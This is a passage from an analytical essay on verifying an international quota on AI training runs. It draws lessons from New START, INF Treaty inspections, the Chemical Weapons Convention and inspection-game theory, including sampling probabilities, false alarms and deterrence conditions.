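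The 180-day rule for changes to a plant would not work in a data centre, where chips fail all the time. The Iran deal offers a better model, because it let Iran replace broken centrifuges one for one with machines of the same type once the IAEA had confirmed the failure. Inspectors could apply the same rule to chips, perhaps by checking failed ones in weekly batches.

The drafters would also have to decide when a run counts. It would be safest to count it from the first day of training, even if it fails, because someone could resume an abandoned run from its checkpoints. The ABM Treaty similarly counted equipment under construction or in storage. Unused runs should lapse at the end of the year, as unused tonnage does under Schedule 1. To allow for urgent safety work, a state might leave one of its four places open in the plan and still give 30 days' notice of the run. If a model already in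 use behaves dangerously in June, researchers could not have planned a run to study it the previous October.

### Where the comparison fails

Yearly accounts work for chemicals because taking or using a chemical reduces the stock. If someone takes a kilogram of sarin from a plant, an inspector who weighs the stock can notice the loss. The same kind of account would not reveal that someone had copied a model, because the original stays where it was. It also would not show how much a model had been used, because answering questions leaves the model unchanged.

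The Chemical Weapons Convention's ceiling of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time has no simple equivalent for AI models. The parties could limit the number of different models a state keeps, but each model could be copied any number of times. They could require the weights to stay on listed machines, as the convention keeps Schedule 1 production in listed plants, but inspectors would then have to check every network connection and portable drive as well as the machines. Destroying a model is also weaker evidence of compliance than destroying a missile launcher. Satellite images could show that a launcher was gone, and a replacement would have taken months to build, whereas deleting a file in front of an inspector removes only that copy.

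The size of the allowance also matters. One tonne is small compared with the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that Russia declared after joining the Convention, and fifteen test launchers could not defend a country against a large missile attack. A state that slightly exceeded either cap would have gained little. But a single extra AI run might produce the model that an agreement was meant to prevent, so the agreement's inspectors could tolerate far less error.

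In one respect the Iran deal is closer to the AI case than the chemical rules are, because it was meant to slow learning. The parties could count and store centrifuges, but they could not take back what Iranian engineers had learned by testing them. Engineers who carry out a permitted AI run will likewise learn methods that work in a forbidden one, which may then need fewer chips or attempts.

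## How reciprocal inspections and standing commissions have worked

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, mostly inspected each other rather than relying on international agencies, whose inspectors check declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention and did so under the Iran deal. From 1988 to 2020, with one break in 2010, each country sent its own officers into the other's missile bases and factories, and commissions of officials from both sides dealt with questions that arose. This record is the best evidence of how much a government will let a rival's inspectors see, and of what happens when one side stops cooperating.

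### One inspection at a missile base

New START, in force from February 2011 to February 2026, limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers carrying at most 1,550 warheads. Twice a year each country gave the other its current totals, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. It also notified the other country when a missile entered or left service. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, each country put a permanent identifying mark on every missile and bomber, and supplied scale drawings of the sites open to inspection. Inspectors therefore had detailed information to check when they arrived.

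To inspect a Russian missile base, the United States gave Russia at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, without naming the base. The team, of no more than ten people, flew to Moscow or to Ulan-Ude in Siberia, where Russian escorts examined its equipment and could hold back anything that might serve another purpose. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base. The Russians then had an hour to stop any missile, and any container or vehicle large enough to hold one, from leaving the base, and 24 hours to bring the inspectors there.

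At the base, Russian officers first stated the number of warheads on each deployed missile, and the Americans then chose one missile to inspect. The Russians opened its front section, keeping the individual warheads covered to hide their design, and the Americans counted them. If the Russians said a covered object was not a nuclear weapon, the Americans could test it with a neutron detector. At the end, the two sides completed a report, in which one side could record a complaint about the inspection and the other could record its reply.

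The order of the steps mattered because the officers had to make a declaration about every missile before they knew which one the Americans would open. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) says that the risk of exposure could deter false declarations. Each country could make ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, so its inspectors looked inside at most ten missiles a year. It could make eight more inspections a year at places that held stored, converted or dismantled weapons.

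The annex allowed the team to bring two 30-metre measuring tapes, ten flashlights and 100 tamper-proof seals. If the team wanted a photograph, the host supplied the camera and took the picture after both sides had agreed on the angle. A measurement within 3% of the declared figure counted as a match, which spared the two countries many arguments over small differences. For a full-size run in the four-run example, a 3% margin would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a third of the amount that makes a run restricted, so the parties could probably accept it.

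Much of this procedure would carry over to a declared data centre. The inspecting state could name one of several sites after landing, hear what each group of chips had done in the past month, and choose one group to examine closely. Freezing the site would be much harder, because an operator can delete records in minutes and would have the whole 32 hours' notice to do it, whereas soldiers can't easily move a twenty-metre missile out of a base in an hour unnoticed. The host state would have to store the records where its own operators could not alter them, long before anyone announced a visit.

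By February 2018 the two countries had carried out 252 inspections between them, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. That equals seven years at the maximum of 36 a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* gives a total of 328 in 2021, which equals nine years at the maximum plus four inspections in early 2020. The countries had also exchanged 21,727 notifications, about six a day. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, so 328 was the final total.

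New START let inspectors visit only places that the other country had declared at some point. For suspicious buildings elsewhere, the parties relied on satellites and other intelligence.

### Living beside the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors made more than 230 visits in its first year, according to the encyclopedia article *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, largely to check the initial declarations and watch the destruction of missiles. After that, each side relied on a quota of short-notice inspections. The US government's International Information Programs put the quota at 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in total for each side. The right to inspect ended on 31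 May 2001.

A declining quota of inspections made sense for the INF Treaty because the two countries had destroyed all their declared missiles by 1991 and had fewer places to check over time. A quota on runs would not get easier to inspect, because the host state would make new restricted runs every year and its engineers would keep learning to do more with the same chips.

The treaty also set up permanent monitoring at one factory in each country. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and went on assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed because of its longer range. The two missiles looked alike from the outside, and both left the plant in closed canisters on railway wagons. American inspectors had to tell them apart without dismantling them.

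According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, each country could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants. The first 22 Soviet inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988 at Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for a banned American missile. At the Soviet plant in Votkinsk, the Americans watched the road and rail exits with infrared sensors that measured the outline of passing traffic. They also built CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railway wagon. The Federation records that the Soviet side had the right to install one at Magna but chose not to.

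CargoScan caused the worst quarrel of the inspection programme. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether the machine was ready for use, and a missile left the plant despite American objections. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the episode the "Votkinsk missile crisis". Officials then agreed on technical and operating changes that met Soviet concerns without making the machine less useful for the treaty's purposes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, CargoScan was scanning wagons by the end of the month.

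This is the closest historical parallel to telling a permitted run from a forbidden one in the same building. It worked because an X-ray could show the differences between the SS-20 and the SS-25. A safety run and a commercial run on the same chips have no comparable physical difference. A guarded gate would be more useful for counting chips. A server that holds eight H100s weighs well over 100 kilograms, and a site with 100,000 chips needs 12,500 of them, so a resident team could record every one that came or went. The same team could do almost nothing to keep a trained model inside, because the model's weights fit on a portable drive.

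### What the commissions settled

Negotiators cannot foresee every question that inspectors will raise, so each of these treaties had a permanent commission of officials from both sides. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, called its commission "an all-important mechanism" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

Much of the commissions' work was clarifying terms and correcting procedures. The Standing Consultative Commission, created for the ABM Treaty and a parallel agreement on offensive missiles, worked out the definition of a test range. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission took up questions that arose at the gates of the Votkinsk and Magna plants. During the first year, according to the Federation of American Scientists, these questions went from the site to the two governments and then to the commission in Geneva. In December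 1989, eighteen months after the treaty took effect, the parties signed a memorandum that changed equipment and procedures at both plants.

New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission first met in April 2011, two months after the treaty entered into force, and had to meet at least twice a year. It amended the procedure for sharing telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. The treaty let the commission make such technical changes without a formal amendment, which legislators would have had to approve, as long as the changes did not affect either country's substantive rights or duties.

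A commission overseeing a run quota would need this power because the computation required for a given ability keeps falling. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, it falls by a factor of about 1.7 between half-yearly meetings. The commission could adjust the FLOP thresholds at each meeting, but lowering a threshold would also change which runs each state may make, so the drafters would have to give the commission explicit authority to change the thresholds.

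None of the three commissions had a neutral chair or a deciding vote, so they could act only if each side agreed. The Iran deal's Joint Commission, by contrast, could advise on access by majority vote. Requiring agreement did little harm when the dispute was small and both governments wanted the treaty to last, as with the excess Soviet test launchers and the X-ray machine. It did more harm in three larger disputes.

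### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, because one in the interior could help guide a missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

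The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission. Soviet officials answered that the radar would track objects in space, and the treaty did not apply that limit on location to space-tracking radars. American analysts pointed out that it resembled known Soviet early-warning radars in design. Neither side changed its position for years. The Soviet government let a group from the US Congress visit in 1987 and halted construction soon afterwards, but still did not admit a violation.

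In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the treaty. Demolition began the following year. By then Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted better relations with the West, and the United States had made removal of the radar a condition for concluding a new treaty on long-range missiles. The two governments could argue about the radar in the commission, but politics outside it resolved the dispute.

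The case shows that a declared purpose can hide a facility's real use. Soviet officials claimed a permitted purpose for the radar, and sticking to that claim gained them six years. The Americans could safely wait because the radar was unfinished and never went into operation. Waiting would be riskier in the AI example, where the 100,000-chip site could complete six full-size runs between two half-yearly commission meetings.

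### The 9M729 missile

American officials told Russia in 2013 that they suspected it of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, and they made the accusation public the next year. The State Department repeated its finding in each annual report from 2014 to 2017, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard website on Russian affairs. Russia denied the accusation. Inspection rights under the treaty had lapsed in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence, and it was reluctant to reveal how it knew.

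In November 2018, Dan Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how Russia had allegedly violated the INF Treaty. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for use at sea or in the air. Russia, he said, first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Neither kind of test looked like a violation by itself, but together they produced a long-range missile on a mobile launcher, which the treaty banned. A state could do the same with AI by training a model under a safety exemption, then giving it legal additional training below the threshold, to end up with a forbidden model. Inspectors who check each run separately could miss this, so they would need to follow each model from one run to the next.

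The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again in December 2017. Russia eventually acknowledged that a missile called the 9M729 existed but put its range at 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign military attachés the missile's launch canister and a launcher, but this could not establish the missile's range, and American officials stayed away. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019 (Atomic Archive, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*), and the treaty ended that August.

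### How New START's checks stopped

The commission failed more completely under New START. Russia and the United States had agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. By June 2022 the United States was ready to receive Russian inspectors again, according to the U.S. State Department (2023). Russia did not send any, and in August it refused to admit an American team, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access. The commission was due to discuss this in Egypt in November, but Russia postponed the meeting and then, according to the Arms Control Association, refused to reschedule it because of American conduct over the war in Ukraine.

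On 28 February 2023 Russia notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending data and notifications the same day. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid and proposed an emergency session of the commission, which Russia rejected. The United States then withheld its own data update and, from 1 June, its notifications, calling these steps lawful countermeasures. They put some pressure on Russia, but each one also left the two countries knowing less about each other.

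Russia said throughout that it would respect the limits, but the United States could only partly check this. The U.S. State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But Russia had been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads when it last reported, and the department thought it might have slightly exceeded that limit for parts of the year. Satellites could still show missiles and submarines, but not how many warheads each missile carried, which the inspections and data exchanges had existed partly to establish. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day President Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead of an extension, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

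In all three disputes the United States found the main problem fairly early. It learned of the radar before it was operational, its accusation that Russia had tested the missile came years before the treaty collapsed, and Russia refused inspectors openly. The parties took six years to end the radar breach and never ended the other two. Better instruments would not have changed these outcomes, so a quota agreement would need to specify in advance what happens while a complaint is open.

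One possible rule would count a disputed run against the accused state's quota until the commission resolves the matter. If the inspecting state had good evidence of a fifth run, the host state would have only three runs the next year. Delay would then hurt the accused state, which it did not in 1983. Either side might make false complaints to slow its rival, so the rule would need a minimum standard of evidence and a limit on such complaints, perhaps one a year.

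### A database of 99 mechanisms

Three disputes between the same two rivals are a narrow basis for designing a verification system. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, offers a broader survey. It uses a database of arms-control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, which lists 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The paper sorts the inspectors into three groups: officers of the parties, staff of an organisation that the treaty created, and staff of an existing organisation.

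Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases and institutional inspectors in 4.9%. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors in 47.4% of cases. The proposed explanation is that two states can easily inspect each other but a hundred cannot, and that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras, electronic seals and sensor stations, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from this that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

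The study grew out of a two-day workshop in April 2026, and its results are only a rough guide. It gives percentages without the counts behind them, and 4.9% could mean just two mechanisms out of 41. It also reports that all ten clauses in the database against interfering with satellites and other national intelligence are in bilateral treaties. Yet the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which had 22 original signatories, contains such a clause, so the database either omits that treaty or classifies it differently.

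The figure on remote monitoring can be read in more than one way, because the type of inspector may have had little to do with the choice of instruments. International agencies inspect nuclear plants and monitor for nuclear explosions, tasks that suit cameras and seismometers, and they have permanent budgets to maintain the equipment. American and Soviet officers mostly counted missiles, and satellites were already available for that. Bilateral inspection also included continuous monitoring at Votkinsk, which lasted more than a decade.

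Any study of existing treaties also has a selection problem, because states tend to sign agreements that they can verify. In 1972 the superpowers limited missile launchers, which their satellites could count, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Agreements that failed because nobody could find an acceptable way to check them do not appear in the database. A good record among signed treaties is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about how well a quota would work on something as hard to see as a training run.

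*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews treaties meant to prevent new nuclear states, limit American and Soviet weapons, and end nuclear testing. For each of these three aims, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure and had detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems did fail. International inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear plants repeatedly missed undeclared ones, most famously in Iraq before 1991. The same caution applies to the paper's encouraging findings, because a failure that nobody discovered would not appear in the record.

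Baker also observes, perhaps more usefully for drafters, that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one. The superpowers accepted inspectors for medium-range missiles before they accepted them for the long-range missiles they cared about most. He recommends building a limited system for AI early, with gaps that governments can close quickly when they have the will. This approach fits a run quota poorly, since one missed run might defeat the agreement. States could still practise verification on ordinary training runs, where a mistake would do little harm.

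### The inspection nobody has demanded

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The host state gets at least twelve hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours. The host may cover equipment, shut down computers and negotiate which rooms they see, an arrangement known as managed access. The 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours.

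No state has used this right since the Convention took effect in 1997. This seems odd, because the United States has publicly accused several parties, including Russia and Iran, of breaking the Convention.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say formal challenge inspections go unused because states do not invoke them when a great power backs the suspect. This is probably part of the answer, since the great power can punish the accuser through trade or diplomacy. But it could not block the inspection itself, because that would take 31 votes in the Council, so there must be other reasons too.

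One reason states have not requested challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention is the risk to the accuser. It has to name a site, which may reveal what its spies or satellites have seen. If the host state cleans the site in the days before access, the inspectors find nothing and the host can claim they have cleared it. Governments have also had less confrontational options, such as asking for clarification in private, and in Syria the OPCW sent fact-finding missions under other arrangements. Some diplomats argue that the right to request an inspection deters violations even when unused. Nobody can test this, because the absence of inspections is consistent with the right being either effective or useless.

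Under New START, by contrast, each country used all 18 of its yearly inspections until the pandemic, whether relations were good or bad. A routine visit implied no accusation, and the host knew that its own inspectors would soon make the return trip. An AI agreement could likewise give each party a few visits a year to sites of its choice, with no need to state a reason. Refusing a visit would then be more unusual than requesting one. The host state would still want some protection against a rival using its visits to tour military laboratories, which managed access could partly provide.

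The Uppsala study proposes a different remedy, in which unusual computing activity automatically triggers an inspection, so no government has to make an accusation. This seems sensible at a declared site with monitoring equipment. It would help less with a hidden data centre. Data on electricity use and chip exports might point to one, but many other things use electricity, and someone would eventually have to decide that a particular warehouse looked suspicious.

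The Convention's timetable is shorter than the Iran deal's 24 days but still slow for AI. It allows 12 hours' notice and 108 hours to gain access, a total of five days. In that time, a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete one small restricted run.

### Who should inspect the runs

If the quota binds only two rivals, precedent strongly favours letting them inspect each other. A government believes its own officers more readily than an international official's summary, especially about a technology it considers vital to national security. It can also send people who know what its intelligence agencies suspect, and therefore where to look. Every host state will worry about this, which is why New START has detailed rules on who may carry a camera.

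Mutual inspection depends on two governments remaining on tolerable terms. Russia complained about reciprocity in 2022, and both sides ended up providing less. An international inspectorate doesn't need a return visit for every visit, and it could report to other countries that want to know whether the quota is holding. But it can still be refused access. Iran removed cameras belonging to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is as neutral as such bodies get.

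Staffing is the usual objection to an international body. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors put an inspector's salary at the nuclear and chemical agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical agency also loses experienced people because it limits most of its staff to seven years' service. A national inspectorate on government pay would have much the same trouble. Yet even inspectors paid at the top of the industry range would cost far less than the chips they monitored. If 30 resident inspectors watched one large site, as at Votkinsk, and each earned $3 million, they would cost $90 million a year. A site with 100,000 H100s, at around $30,000 per chip, would have spent about $3 billion on them.

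The harder problem is finding people whom both sides trust. Few engineers understand the largest training runs, and nearly all of them have worked for, or may hope to work for, the companies they would inspect. But careful people with a few months' training can do most of the work, such as reading serial numbers, checking seals and recording deliveries. The American agency for INF inspections grew from 40 staff to 250 and drew on military officers, civilian specialists and sergeants who served as translators. A run quota would need a small group of AI specialists for the FLOP estimate and the purpose of each run, and a larger staff for everything else.

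The Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little. AI inspection manuals would need constant revision, since the Uppsala paper puts the cycle of change in AI at 6 to 24 months. Two states can revise a manual faster than a hundred can, at least while they are talking to each other. An international body could keep technical staff working on revisions through a political crisis, though the parties would still have to accept the result.

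For two rivals, mutual inspection with a small joint technical secretariat seems the better starting point. The secretariat would store both sides' declarations, maintain the monitoring equipment and keep records safe if visits stopped. Other states could join later, and the secretariat might then grow into a full inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors recommend building an international organisation at once, but they are considering a treaty with many members.

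China and the United States have never had an arms-control treaty under which each inspects the other, so they would have almost no shared precedent to build on. China has, however, exchanged inspections with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours under a 1997 agreement on border forces, and it receives international nuclear and chemical inspectors.

That may be starting to change. In October 2026, CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that US and Chinese officials were discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities. The Chinese side had raised the idea first, earlier that year. According to Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites as fears grow*, the sites under discussion include the US Department of Energy's national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, and the Americans are also willing to discuss nuclear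 test sites. Most of the conversations have taken place alongside meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

The talks are informal, and there is no agreement. A visit would not oblige either country to reveal the size of its arsenal or to accept a limit on it. Trump and Xi reportedly did not discuss the idea directly at their September summit. To arrange a visit, the two governments would still have to settle practical matters such as who may enter, what they may carry and what the host may cover up. The same officials would face those questions again when arranging data centre inspections.

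## What inspection theory says about how many checks are enough

Inspectors can seldom look at everything, so they check a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Inspection theory is the mathematics of choosing that sample when the other side may be trying to hide something. Mathematicians began developing it in the early 1960s for arms-control problems much like this one. Two states can use it to calculate how likely a given number of checks is to expose a hidden run, but they still have to decide what likelihood is high enough.

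### Sampling the hours of a year

Suppose the declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents keeps a complete record of its computing, divided into hours. The inspecting state picks some of the hours at random and checks each one, for instance by having part of the recorded computation repeated. Its chance of finding a hidden run depends on three numbers:

- N, the hours in the record
- d, the hours in which the host state carried out the hidden run
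- n, the hours that the inspecting state checks

A randomly chosen hour belongs to the hidden run with probability d/N, and misses it with probability 1 − d/N. If the choices are independent of one another, all n of them miss with probability (1 − d/N)^n. The detection probability, the chance that at least one check hits the run, is therefore

detection probability = 1 − (1 − d/N)^n

In the four-run example, the smallest restricted run is 10^25 FLOP, which takes the whole site about 69 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a single check has a 0.8% chance of hitting such a run. For a detection probability of 95%, the formula gives about 380 checked hours, or 4% of the year. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP lasts 694 hours, so 37 checks give the same probability.

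The host state gains nothing by using fewer chips for longer. On a tenth of the chips, the run would take ten times as long but still use 6.9 million of the site's 876 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). An inspecting state that samples chip-hours at random therefore has the same chance of picking one from the run however the host state arranges it.

All this assumes that checking a violating hour always reveals the violation. If it does so only with probability q, then q × d/N replaces d/N in the formula:

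| Chance that a check exposes a violating hour (q) | Hours to check for 95% detection | Detection probability with 380 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 380 | 95% |
| 50% | 760 | 78% |
| 10% | 3,800 | 26% |

The table assumes that checks fail independently, which is optimistic. If the host state has found a way to disguise its training as customer service, every check may fail for the same reason, and checking more hours won't help. If there is a 10% chance that the host state has a method that defeats every check, the detection probability can't exceed 90%, even if the inspecting state checks all 8,760 hours in a year. Beyond a certain point, spending money on a second kind of check does more good than repeating the first.

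The record may also be false. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, Dresher (1962) pointed out that the inspected party may tamper with the set of items the inspectors sample from. A host state could log 69 hours of hidden training as a power failure, and a sample of working hours would never include them. The inspecting state therefore has to confirm that the record covers every hour. As with New START's warhead declarations, the host state must also commit to the record before it learns what the inspectors will choose.

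### False alarms

A check can also raise an alarm about an hour of perfectly legal work, perhaps because a faulty chip gave a slightly different answer the second time. Suppose this happens in 0.1% of checks. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year of 380 checks is

1 − 0.999^380 ≈ 32%

An honest host state would face a false alarm about one year in three. If both states undergo the same checks, the chance that at least one of them faces a false alarm in a given year is 53%.

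An alarm is therefore weak evidence of a hidden run. If the inspecting state initially put the chance of a hidden run that year at 5%, an alarm should raise its estimate to only about 14%. A government that made a public accusation after every alarm would usually be wrong. Under the rule suggested in the previous section, a disputed run counts against the accused state's quota. If each alarm led to a complaint, an honest state would lose one of its four runs roughly every three years.

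The parties could require two alarms in a year before anyone makes a complaint. That would cut the yearly chance of a false complaint from 32% to about 6%, but it would also cut the chance of detecting a real 69-hour run by 15 percentage points, to about 80%. Following up each alarm with a different test of the same hour would probably be better. If the second test also had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and its errors had different causes, the yearly chance of a false complaint would fall to about 0.04%.

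Too many false alarms can also remove the reason to comply. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) observe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because a state that keeps its promises may be punished anyway.

### Why visits must be unpredictable

The host state chooses when to cheat and can watch the inspectors come and go, but the sampling formula assumes that the hidden run occurs at random. Dresher therefore treated inspection as a two-player game. The inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a larger number of periods, and the other player can count the visits and violates at most once. Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* describes the same problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler.

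Suppose inspectors visit once a year, in one of four quarters. The host state gains 1 if it cheats unnoticed, loses 1 if the visit catches it, and gets 0 if it complies. A visit that always comes in the second quarter is useless, because the host state will cheat in another quarter and gain 1. Choosing the quarter at random, with a 25% chance for each, is better, but the host state can still wait for the visit and then cheat in the time that remains. It gains 1 this way unless the visit falls in the last quarter, when it gets 0, so its average gain is 0.75.

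The best schedule gives each of the first three quarters a 20% chance of a visit and the last quarter a 40% chance. The host state's average gain is then 0.6, whether it cheats at once or waits. The last quarter's chance is higher because a visit held back until then leaves the host state no safe time to cheat.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives formulas for any number of visits and periods. Over twelve months with the same rewards, the host state's average gain is 0.85 with one visit, 0.42 with four and 0.04 with eight. The penalty matters as much as the number of visits. If the penalty for being caught is ten times the gain from cheating, four visits reduce the average gain to about 0.01.

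His version also lets the host state cheat several times, with different rewards. For a thief of nuclear material, the last theft may be the most valuable because it completes a bomb. The last of several runs that train the same model could be the most valuable for a similar reason. As long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the best inspection schedule does not depend on how many violations the host state plans or has already got away with, numbers the inspecting state would not know.

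An inspector can do better by announcing the odds of a visit in advance and binding itself to them, perhaps by spinning a roulette wheel in front of both parties each month. In 1966, Michael Maschler showed this for a single violation, and von Stengel later extended the result to several. The host state then complies as long as any visits remain, which spares both sides the crisis that would follow if an inspector caught it cheating, but it can cheat safely after the last visit.

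New START had this weakness in principle because it fixed the number of inspections a year. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency instead. If a public draw gave a one-in-three chance of a visit each month, there would be four visits in an average year, and the host state would never know that it was safe from inspection. Its average gain from cheating would be 0.33, compared with 0.42 if the number of visits were fixed at four. But in about one year in twenty there would be one visit or none, and the inspecting state's legislature might object.

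These games assume that inspectors see only what is happening at the time of the visit. A tamper-proof record weakens that assumption, because an inspector who arrives in December can still sample an hour of the record from March. The host state then can't avoid being caught by waiting for the visits to run out before it cheats, unless it waits until the inspectors have drawn their last sample.

### Finding out in time

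A good chance of detection is of limited use if detection comes too late. Suppose inspectors visit a site once a quarter on fixed dates. A host state that starts a 69-hour run the day after a visit will finish about 87 days before the next one. Even a full-size run of 29 days would end about two months before the inspectors returned. If the visit dates were random and the inspectors could see only what was running that day, one visit would have about a 3% chance of catching a 69-hour run in that quarter and about a 32% chance of catching a 29-day run.

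The International Atomic Energy Agency has traditionally aimed to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. The deadline is three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. These deadlines are based on estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into the core of a weapon, so inspectors come more often when the material could be converted sooner.

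By that reasoning, the deadline for detecting an AI run would be very short, because a finished model is ready to use and easy to copy. To stop a hidden run, the inspecting state has to detect it before it finishes. Physical visits can hardly achieve this, because inspectors would have to come every 69 hours, or 127 times a year, to be sure of arriving during the smallest restricted run.

Sampling from a continuous record can detect a run sooner with the same number of checks. If the inspecting state spreads its 380 sampled hours randomly over the year, it checks about one hour a day, and on average three of those hours fall within a 69-hour run. If it gets each result within a few hours, it will often find the run while it is still under way. If it saves the checks for a quarterly visit, it has the same 95% chance of finding the run but may find it nearly three months late.

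### What detection has to outweigh

Late detection can still deter. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), inspections deter a violation if the inspected party can expect to gain less from illegal behaviour than from legal behaviour. In its simplest form, the condition is

detection probability × cost of being caught > gain from the violation

This form assumes that the host state keeps the gain even if the inspecting state catches it cheating. That seems right for a finished model, which the host state would probably still have after an accusation. If the inspecting state could take the gain away, a lower chance of detection would be enough.

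For a hidden 69-hour run, assuming every check of a violating hour works, the condition gives these figures:

| Cost of being caught, as a multiple of the gain | Detection probability needed | Hours to check in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 14 |
| 3 | 33% | 52 |
| 2 | 50% | 88 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 204 |
| 1.05 | 95% | About 380 |
| Below 1 | Impossible | No number is enough |

The 95% figure is arbitrary. If a violation would bring severe sanctions and only a small advantage, checking one hour a week would be enough. But if a government believes that one hidden run would give it a lasting lead over its rival, there may be no realistic penalty that outweighs the gain, in which case even certain detection would not deter it. The number of checks needed therefore depends on what each state would gain from a violation and lose if caught, which the other state can only estimate.

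Coe and Vaynman suggest where the cost might come from. In their model, a state that cheats and gets caught loses the benefits of the deal, because the other side goes back to arming or to war. If cheating itself costs little, their condition for compliance simplifies to

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × A

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of a deal, which the monitoring side can use to reward compliance. A is the advantage of successful arming over the punishment for getting caught.

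Suppose cheating is slow, with a 10% chance of success per period, where a period is the time one side has to cheat before the other receives new information and responds. Without monitoring, S has to be at least as large as A. With 90% detection, S needs to be only 11% of A, so monitoring makes a deal far easier to sustain. If cheating is fast, with a 90% chance of success per period, the same detection rate lowers the required benefit S only to 91% of A. A 69-hour run counts as fast cheating under quarterly reports, but daily checks make it slower. The model assumes that everyone learns immediately when arming has succeeded, which may well not be true of a hidden AI model.

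### What inspectors see besides violations

Coe and Vaynman argue that more checks don't always improve an agreement, because inspection also exposes secrets that have nothing to do with compliance. A deal needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the other. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the host state can safely allow, no deal is possible. In their model, the two sides can always find a deal when monitoring reveals only whether each side is complying, however tempting it is to cheat.

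They test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view, but not armies or air forces. Limiting those would have required inspectors, and British officials feared inspectors would discover what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s, American officials first demanded inspections anywhere at any time under the INF Treaty, then decided they could not accept such inspections themselves. The treaty became possible after both sides settled for narrower access.

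The third case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons work to hide. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons.

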